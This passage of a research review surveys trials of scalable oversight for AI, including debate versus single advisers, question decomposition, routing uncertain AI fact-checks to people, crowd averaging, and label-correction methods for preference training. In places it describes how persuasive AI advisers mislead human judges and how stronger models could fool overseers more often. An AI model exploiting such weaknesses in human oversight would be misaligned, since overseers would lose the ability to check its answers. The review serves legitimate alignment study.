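After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations suggest this was because many looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." But the questions were specialised, and a non-expert could easily miss the decisive fact in 20 minutes. Experts also thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

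Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose that a search exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing wrong should then raise their confidence in the AI from 75% to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%,

and should do so on the wrong answers too, because they can't tell which those are. The mistake is to treat a weak search as a strong one. Everyone in the study also saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the study can't show what they would have concluded without it.

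Recchia and colleagues say that their null result applies only to the simple methods they tested and is weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test debates with several rounds, expert judges, or questions with more than two options. They planned the main study to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

### Debates with human judges

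Debate has done better in several trials. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who must argue for one of two answers, assigned by the researchers. The assigned answer is correct half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had the full story and could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In about half of the consultancies that misled a judge, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser, whereas in a debate the opponent can supply it.

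The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers and at finding useful quotations. In 2024, Khan and colleagues did find an advantage when language models debated, also about texts hidden from the judge. Recchia and colleagues note that in those experiments, stronger single advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more.

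Michael's judges began with almost no opinion about the stories, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people on a subject they already had opinions about, COVID-19. Its judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. Both groups assessed factual claims, for example that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy lowered it by more than seven points among people with mainstream beliefs. Among the sceptics, consultancy raised accuracy by five points, and debate had no reliable advantage over it.

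In the newest trial, the AI had no private source. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. In each experiment, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Trial | Debaters | What only the debaters had | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
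|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The story | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Scientific sources to cite | 63% before, 70% after | 61% before, 60% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing beyond the model's own knowledge | 41% before, 58% after | 51% before, 49% after |

The 16-point gain in the last row is statistically significant but easy to overrate, because the debate group happened to start well below 50%. People who ignored the debate and flipped a coin would have gained nine points on average. The final figures of 58% and 49% come from groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, so the gap between them could easily be chance.

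Still, the results suggest that debate helps most when the debaters can show judges decisive evidence that the judges lack. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate did not reliably help AI judges because those judges often had the facts already. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%.

### How often the AI is right

In all these debates, one side is right and the other wrong, and the single advisers are wrong about half the time. Recchia's participants knew that their AI was usually right, and it was right 75% of the time. The next table shows the judges' accuracy when their single adviser was right and when it was wrong. Some entries are calculated from the published totals.

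| Adviser | Adviser right | Judge right when adviser was right | Judge right when adviser was wrong | Judge right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael) | 50% | about 88% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael) | 50% | 74% | 87% | 80% |
| GPT-4o (Rahman) | 49% | 84% | 37% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 (Recchia's preliminary study) | 75% | 82% | 38% | 71% |

Judges in Rahman's and Recchia's trials trusted their advisers almost equally. Recchia's judges scored 11 points higher, mainly because their adviser was right more often. But only Rahman's judges scored higher than they would have by always accepting the adviser's answer, because doing so would have earned just 49% in Rahman's trial, compared with 75% in Recchia's.

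Debate's success against advisers who are wrong half the time therefore doesn't show that it would beat accepting the answers of an AI that is usually right. If accuracy were the only aim, a judge who is right 84% of the time after debates would do better to accept every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial with human judges in which an oversight method beat a leading model that argued for whichever answer it preferred. Carro's trial isn't an example, because the researchers again assigned the positions.

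### Dividing a question among people who see only a part

The research organisation Ought tested whether people can each handle a small piece of a task without seeing the rest. Amplification depends on this, whereas a debate judge usually reads the whole exchange.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 programmers took ten-minute turns working on mathematical programming problems. Each programmer inherited the previous one's notes and code. One programmer working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In 48 hours of total work, the relay teams solved four of the 40 problems they started.

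The longest chain had 41 players and failed partly because of one wrong line of code. Nobody found the error because a ten-minute turn was too short to understand the whole program. One player recalled spending an entire turn reading a ten-page document. Players made progress more easily when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans did not run a proper comparison with people working alone. Most players were new to the format, so better strategies might have helped. Players also had to work out for themselves how to divide the work. In related experiments, Ought (2018) let fully informed participants answer the less interesting subquestions so that the other participants could concentrate on those that tested whether dividing the work is effective.

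Ought (2020) later had experts divide the arguments in advance. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The claim passed only if every step passed.

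Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true claims from false ones. When judges also saw subclaims and quotations, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. The 69% figure depended on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data, and other settings gave between 55% and 67%.

The judges' errors were partly noise, since different people gave very different estimates for the same step. The estimates were also biased upward, averaging above 50% on most steps even when the claim was false. The best setting compensated for this by using roughly the lowest estimate for each step, but Ought could find that setting only because it knew which claims were true. Irving's proposal to let a debater overrule a small fraction of the judge's answers would be hard to apply to judges like these, because the fraction might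 have to be large.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a check that passes a false claim from a person who carries out a check incorrectly. Ought's experiment had both problems. Judges often failed to notice that the quotations left out something essential, which is a human mistake. But the rules also made some flaws impossible to expose. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were older, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to show it. More votes on that step would not have helped, because the judges never saw the information they needed.

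### Asking people only where the AI is unsure

The condition for beating deference suggests another approach, asking people about only the cases where the AI is often wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and gave a verdict on each sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the fact-checker's confidence.

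When that confidence was 62% or lower, a majority vote among people decided instead. This applied to 280 sentences.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

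People would have to reject the AI's wrong verdicts about seven times as often as its right ones to beat it on all the sentences, but only one and a half times as often to beat it on the uncertain sentences.

Jain and colleagues also compared nine ways of presenting the fact-checker's work on these sentences. In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) had described the aim as avoiding both over-trust, where people do worse than they would alone because the AI is wrong, and under-trust, where people ignore an AI that is right. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict together helped a lot when the verdict was right, but made people less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both verdicts made no clear difference in either case, perhaps because people ignored them.

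Accuracy improved overall only in the format that showed people the search results and selected quotations but no verdict. Compared with unaided raters, they were right more often when the AI was right (79% versus 71%) and did no worse when it was wrong. This is consistent with the confirmation-bias trial, in which people saw a verdict first and then searched for reasons to doubt it.

The last row of the table probably overstates the benefit of the evidence, because those ratings came from a later round, when some raters had more practice. Among ratings collected at the same time, evidence raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences only from 69% to 73%. In a still later round, unaided raters had improved so much that evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Assigning uncertain cases to people still helped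 in that round.

### What applies to today's models

Most of these trials used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, used in the newest trial, is no longer among the strongest either. The accuracy figures therefore can't be used as estimates for current systems. In Michael's trial, judges caught GPT-4 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, but caught human advisers only 60% of the time. A current model that argues better than GPT-4 might mislead judges more often.

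The findings about people are more likely to last. People will probably still read too much into a search that finds nothing and follow a confident verdict when it is wrong. Better models also make it harder for a judge to do better than accepting every AI answer. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a judge who wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers has to catch more than 95% of its wrong ones to improve on accepting them all.

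It is less clear whether debate works better when the debaters are more skilled. When skilled humans replaced GPT-4 as debaters and consultants, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% after debates and fell from 80% to 74% after consultancies. This is encouraging for debate, but *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) warns that the benefit may fade on harder questions, where debaters may struggle to explain their reasoning. It also notes that a judge can reject a wrong answer without finding the real error, and most trials record only the verdict. The trials used short exchanges about fairly simple questions, so they did not test the long arguments with hidden flaws that worried Barnes and Christiano.

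Google DeepMind's method could still work with stronger models, as long as people do better than the AI in some cases and the AI's confidence identifies those cases. Researchers have to check both conditions again for each new model. Jain and colleagues could check them because careful human raters had already labelled every sentence as accurate or not, but nobody has such labels for work that the best human raters can't judge.

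## Trials of methods for averaging and correcting judgments

Assigning uncertain cases to people helps only if people judge those cases well. Some researchers have tried to improve the judgments by averaging them or by helping people avoid known mistakes. Others accept flawed judgments and change how a model learns from them.

### Averaging several people

Averaging just two or three people's guesses removes a lot of error. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes an experiment in which people guessed a price that was really $69. A single guess was off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. If the errors had been independent and centred on the right price, the averages of two and three guesses would have been off by roughly $32 and $26, so the guessers probably shared some of their error.

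Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to nearly 2,000 people. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular answer for the rest. On average, it ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers to the same question. Over a whole subject of 20 questions, the crowd ranked at about the 85th percentile, because it seldom did badly, while even the best individuals sometimes did.

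In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed a much larger set of guesses, almost 1.2 million entries from three yearly competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. The chain offered €100,000 for the best estimate of how many objects were in a large plastic champagne glass.

| Year | Objects in the glass | Crowd's estimate | Error | Share of individual guesses the crowd beat |
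|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 12,564 | 10,168 | −19% | 90% |
| 2014 | 23,363 | 15,986 | −32% | 84% |
| 2015 | 22,186 | 41,278 | +86% | about 50% |

The crowd's estimate here is the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses so that a few enormous ones don't dominate. The ordinary average was at least 346% too high every year and was more accurate than only 10% to 14% of the guesses. Averaging therefore works only on a suitable scale, and someone has to choose that scale without knowing the answer.

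In the 2015 study, a first guess had a mean squared error of about 3.45 on the logarithmic scale. The error that the whole crowd shared accounts for (ln 1.86)², or about 0.39, of that. Averaging everyone's guesses therefore removes nearly nine-tenths of a single person's squared error, but the average is still 86% too high, and more guesses would not improve it.

### When people see one another's answers

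Averaging works less well when people influence one another. In a study by Simoiu and colleagues, crowds whose members saw the crowd's current answer before giving their own did worse than crowds whose members answered alone. Showing people the three most recent answers, or three from the most confident participants, made little difference.

In a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people's estimates converged after they saw one another's answers, but the group did not become more accurate. Anyone who looked only at the final answers might have mistaken the greater agreement for better evidence. Annotators should therefore probably rate an AI's answer before they see anyone else's rating.

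People can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers. Simoiu and colleagues describe a fantasy football league in which thousands of people predicted results "against the spread", meaning after applying a handicap that bookmakers set to even out the game. Favourites and underdogs were equally likely to win with the handicap, but the crowd picked the favourite in more than 90% of games.

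Discussion can make averaged judgments more accurate if people talk in small, separate groups. Fleischfresser's *Crowds within crowds are wiser still* reports on an Argentinian experiment that Joaquin Navajas and colleagues published in 2018. At a live event, 5,180 people answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual guesses.

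People in a group can explain their reasoning and drop absurd guesses, whereas a simple average includes every guess. If the groups are kept separate, one persuasive speaker can't sway them all. But Koriat found in 2015 that discussion improved accuracy on questions where individuals did better than chance and reduced it where they did worse. Discussion may therefore strengthen a misconception that most of the group already holds.

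### Asking the same person again

A method that needs fewer people is to average two guesses by the same person. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants later had to give, unexpectedly, a second, different guess for each question. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance. The table gives the mean squared errors.

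| Experiment | When people guessed again | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | Immediately | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Immediately | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Second guesses were worse than first guesses, but averaging the two still reduced the error compared with the first guess, by 8% to 10% in three of the four rows and by 18% in Vul and Pashler's delayed group. Steegen and colleagues therefore call the evidence for waiting mixed. In the casino data, averaging reduced the error by 16% to 18% when people entered both guesses at once and by about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. Those players chose when to guess, so other differences between them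 may explain part of this gap.

Repeated guesses help less than a second person because people repeat their own biases. Van Dolder and van den Assem split each error into a bias that the whole crowd shares (μ), a personal bias with variance τ², and random variation from one guess to the next with variance σ². One person's average over unlimited guesses has an expected squared error of

μ² + τ²,

while the average of single guesses from T people has

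μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T.

Averaging unlimited guesses from one person is as accurate as averaging one guess from each of T people when T = 1 + σ²/τ². In the casino data, the variance of personal bias (τ²) was about twice that of the random part (σ²), so T was about 1.5. Players also improved over repeated guesses, and including that improvement raised T to between 1.6 and 2.1. Neither kind of averaging reduces μ, the bias everyone shares.

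Averaging a person's repeated answers can stop helping once that person becomes skilled. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate and gave nearly the same answer each time, so averaging their own answers no longer helped, though averaging across people still did. Repeated judgments may help more with annotators who compare AI answers, because in one trial they repeated their own choices only 68% of the time.

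### Confidence and separate scores

People sometimes know which of their judgments are shaky, so a developer could give confident judgments more weight. Bahrami and colleagues tested a version of this in 2010 with pairs of people who looked for a faint visual target and discussed any disagreement. Suppose that each person's sensitivity, s, is the strength of the signal divided by the noise in that person's perception. If the pair add up their impressions, each in proportion to its owner's confidence, the sensitivity of the pair is

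(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Under this formula, two equally good observers are 41% more sensitive together than alone. But if one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the pair's sensitivity is 0.92, so the better observer would do better alone. The pair gains only if the weaker member is at least 41% as sensitive as the stronger one. The results broadly matched the formula, since partners with similar sensitivity benefited from working together and those with very different sensitivity did not.

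The formula assumes that more confident answers are more accurate. Koriat showed in 2012 that taking the more confident of two people's answers improves accuracy on questions that most people get right, but lowers it on questions that most people get wrong, because the people who get those wrong tend to be more confident. AISI's research agenda lists confidence weighting, pooling and discussion as ways that might improve the training signal.

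Scoring several criteria separately before giving an overall verdict can also reduce noise, because it makes it harder for one striking feature to influence everything else. Kahneman recalled designing such an interview for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored six traits one at a time, and the total predicted soldiers' later performance better than the overall impressions the army had used before. An overall impression formed after the six scores did about as well as the total.

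This method depends on choosing the right criteria. Spangher's comparison of written criteria with learned preferences suggests that written criteria miss part of what people value in creative work. If all annotators use the same incomplete list, their ratings may agree more closely but omit the same qualities.

### Considering the opposite

Averaging a person's first judgment with a second one reduces their bias only if the second draws on different reasons. The second judgment does not have to be very accurate. If the right answer is 100 and the first guess is 110, the average is closer than the first guess whenever the second guess is between 70 and 110. An error in the opposite direction can therefore be up to three times as large as the first error.

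Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again. The others simply guessed again. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 4.1% for the first group and 0.3% for the second. Averaging the first guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1%.

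White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed Herzog and Hertwig's data and found no advantage to considering the opposite over simply guessing again. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each of a student's 40 dates and taken the median. If a student improves by ten years on 19 dates and not at all on the other 21, the median improvement is zero, although the average is almost five years. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first date 20% of the time, which gave no improvement on those dates, compared with under 1% in the other group.

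White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By this measure, the error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied that it was legitimate to count people's reluctance to change an answer, but accepted that the advantage depends on the measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that guessing twice helps, but only weak evidence that considering the opposite helps more.

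### Debiasing training

Training can reduce a bias when the trainers know what an unbiased answer would be. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) tested computer games and videos that taught people about common biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. The games, which also gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced bias scores by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% both times.

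People might do better on tests after debiasing training only because the tests resemble the training. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) addressed this with 290 graduate students, who worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told them that the case was related to the training. Students who had already done the training were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, the one that fitted the hypothesis suggested by the case. This is encouraging, but the study covers only one decision, and the course timetable, rather than random assignment, determined who trained before doing the case.

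Annotators could take the same kind of training. It would help most with biases that psychologists have already identified and can test with clear examples. Trainers would not write exercises about a blind spot they share with annotators.

### Showing both frames and resolving contradictions

A developer can reduce framing effects by describing each option completely, without having to train anyone. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions removed more than half, but not all, of the gap between wordings.

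Another approach is to show the same person both wordings of a question and ask them to resolve any contradiction. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003), LeBoeuf and Shafir compared people who enjoy thinking hard with people who don't. The first wording affected both groups about equally, but those who enjoy thinking hard were more likely to answer consistently when they later saw the other wording. Their consistency could therefore preserve the influence of whichever wording came first.

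Economists have run similar experiments with the axioms of rational choice. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which general rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow, and paid them in a way that encouraged honest answers. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule or keep both. Many participants endorsed the standard rules and changed their choices to fit.

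*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports a study in which 596 students made choices about hypothetical retirement investments and then revised them. The revised choices were more consistent with most, but not all, of the axioms of expected utility theory.

These results suggest that people regard some of their contradictions as mistakes, but the results are less useful for finding out what people really prefer. Participants may revise a choice because an experimenter has drawn attention to it, or because a simple rule is easier to defend than a feeling about a lottery. The agreement may also depend on hearing only one side, since Slovic and Tversky's participants read opposing arguments and remained divided.

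### Repairing the demonstrations

In AI training, developers can keep people's flawed judgments and use them differently. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when both the example answers and the comparisons between answers contain errors. They compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO reduces

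−log σ(β[m(preferred) − m(rejected)]),

where m is the log of how many times more probable an answer has become since this stage of training began, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Ye and colleagues found that no setting of β worked well with unreliable comparisons. The model learned the judge's mistakes when β was low, and a high β kept it from changing enough to unlearn the errors it had copied from the demonstrations.

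Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations. Each round has five steps.

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it did not see, so that it can't simply repeat the errors it memorised.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace an existing answer if the judge prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the answers per round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
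5. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the updated set.

In most of the experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable human. It wrote the demonstrations, and another version of it judged the comparisons. A larger model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems changed as follows.

| Training method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
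| DPO adjusted for randomly flipped labels (rDPO) | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The adjustment in the middle row assumes that labels are wrong at random, and it did not help. Ye and colleagues attribute this to systematic errors in their judge, which came from faulty reasoning rather than chance.

They say that refinement improves the demonstrations as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. This is exactly right only if new answers are as often right as the ones they might replace. Suppose the new answer is right and the old one wrong on a fraction v of questions, and the reverse is true on a fraction u. A judge who picks the right answer with probability q changes the share of right answers by

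vq − u(1 − q).

This is positive only if q exceeds u/(u + v). If v is 5% and u is 15%, the judge has to be right more than 75% of the time. The calculation leaves out the limit on replacements, but it suggests why refinement could stall or do harm once the model's new answers are no better than the existing ones. When Ye and colleagues replaced answers without using a judge, accuracy fell on every task.

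Another trial used human annotators, who had one or two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. One annotator, asked to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest. Another then replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model more than DPO did. However, the results looked most like the simulations with reliable comparisons, so these annotators may have been fairly good judges, and the trial doesn't show what happens when judges are often fooled.

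Refinement uses people's comparisons of answers as its standard, so it can correct a mistake people make when writing but notice when reading. If they prefer a wrong answer to the right one when they see both, refinement will add the wrong answer to the training set.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each annotator is. Their method keeps every annotator, whereas filtering out inconsistent ones requires deciding whom to exclude.

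Dawid and Skene's method, published in 1979, assumes that each comparison has one true label: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. Starting with provisional labels, it estimates how often each annotator gives each response for each true label. It then recalculates the probable true labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

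Huang and colleagues discard the comparisons that the method labels as ties. On the rest, they use DPO or a similar method but reduce the influence of pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. If p is the share of the reliability-weighted vote for one answer, agreement is

s = 1 + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The weight in training is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1). With λ = 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote has 0.51. The close vote still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

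They tested the method with two language models, three training methods and two sets of human comparisons. Of the 36 scores on automated benchmarks, 32 rose, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and four fell slightly. With DPO and Llama 3 8B, the win rate on a set of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had made a model worse. In one case, ordinary training had reduced the win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and the new method raised it to 25.6%, still below its original level.

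It's unclear how much of the gain comes from identifying reliable people. One data set didn't include annotators' identities, so the researchers treated all first ratings as coming from one person, all second ratings as coming from another, and so on. The method still improved most scores. The share of comparisons labelled as ties also rose from about 12% to about 30% in both data sets, so part of the benefit may come from dropping unclear cases.

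Removing the pairs annotators felt least confident about worked less well. It raised the win rate on difficult requests only slightly, from 43.7% to 45.2%, and lowered one of the other two scores. Confidence filtering has rarely been tested on a trained model.

The method's true labels come entirely from the annotators, so it can mistake a shared bias for reliability. Imagine that three of five annotators are taken in by confident prose and therefore agree with one another. The method might estimate that they are right 90% of the time and the two dissenters 60% of the time. With two possible labels that are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the three are right when the other two disagree would be

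(0.9/0.1)³ × (0.4/0.6)² = 324 to 1.

A simple count would have recorded a vote of three to two. The training weight would remain fairly low because two people disagreed, but the model would learn the wrong label.

### Correcting AI labels with a smaller set of human ones

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) correct cheap but biased AI labels. They use a small number of trusted labels to estimate the AI judge's bias, then subtract it.

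Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 similar pairs, which people have also judged, the AI picks the longer answer 68% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The AI therefore picks the longer answer about 13 points more often than people do, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 70 − 13 = 57%.

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the loss that DPO minimises:

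corrected loss = loss on the large set with AI labels − (loss on the small set with AI labels − loss on the small set with trusted labels).

If the answers in the small set come from a different source, the method also gives more weight to the pairs that resemble those in the large set. The researchers tested it on three tasks after deliberately adding a bias to each AI judge. The table shows win rates when 20% of the labels were trusted.

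| Task | Bias added to the AI judge | DPO on the mixed labels | With the correction | DPO with all labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | Prefers the answer listed first | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summarising | Prefers longer answers | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Prefers answers like its own | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between mixed and fully trusted labels. In summarising, it helped even when only 5% of the labels were trusted. The gain in dialogue is less certain, since each figure has a margin of error of about two points and comes from a single training run.

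A sentiment model supplied the trusted labels for the film reviews, Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the summaries and dialogues, and the same models scored the results. When a GPT model scored the results instead, the gain fell from 2.8 to 2.2 points for summaries and from 2.6 to 1.6 points for dialogues. The experiment therefore shows that the method can bring a model closer to one judge's preferences despite biased labels from another. It did not test trusted labels from humans, which would also contain noise and disagreement.

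The main comparisons also leave out the simpler option of training on the trusted labels alone. In the example with 10,000 pairs, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human labels alone only if the AI and the humans disagree on less than about a quarter of the pairs. In the experiments, they disagreed on 33% to 37%. Training a model differs from estimating one percentage, so the correction may still be worthwhile, but a comparison with the trusted 20% alone would show whether the AI labels added anything.

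### Where the standard comes from

Correcting a shared error requires a standard outside the judgments that contain it. In debiasing training, the standard is the trainer's knowledge of the right answer. For framing effects, it is the principle that wording alone shouldn't matter. That principle can expose a contradiction but doesn't determine which answer to keep. Xia and colleagues use a second set of labels. If the people who provide those labels also prefer longer answers, the correction will make the AI judge's preference match theirs and leave the rest of the bias in place.

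| Method | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence | Tested on a trained model in these studies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging several people | Random error and differing personal biases | Strong | Only as a baseline |
| Averaging one person's repeated judgments | Random variation within the person | Strong, but the gain is small | No |
| Weighting by confidence | Random error | Moderate; can backfire when most people are wrong | Yes, by dropping unsure judgments, with mixed results |
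| Discussion in small, separate groups | Random error and individual mistakes | Moderate; one very large trial | No |
| Scoring criteria separately | One impression colouring the whole verdict | Moderate | No |
| Considering the opposite | Personal bias | Weak; the advantage depends on the measure | No |
| Debiasing training | Known, shared biases | Moderate; one field test | No |
| Showing both frames | Framing effects | Moderate; removes more than half of the gap | No |
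| Resolving contradictions | Incoherent choices | Moderate that people revise, weak that they reach the right answer | No |
| Iterative label refinement | Errors in demonstrations that judges can recognise | Moderate; mostly simulated judges | Yes |
| Reliability-aware training | Unreliable annotators | Moderate; real human labels, automated scoring | Yes |
| Correcting AI labels | An AI judge's bias relative to trusted labels | Moderate; added biases and no human labels | Yes |
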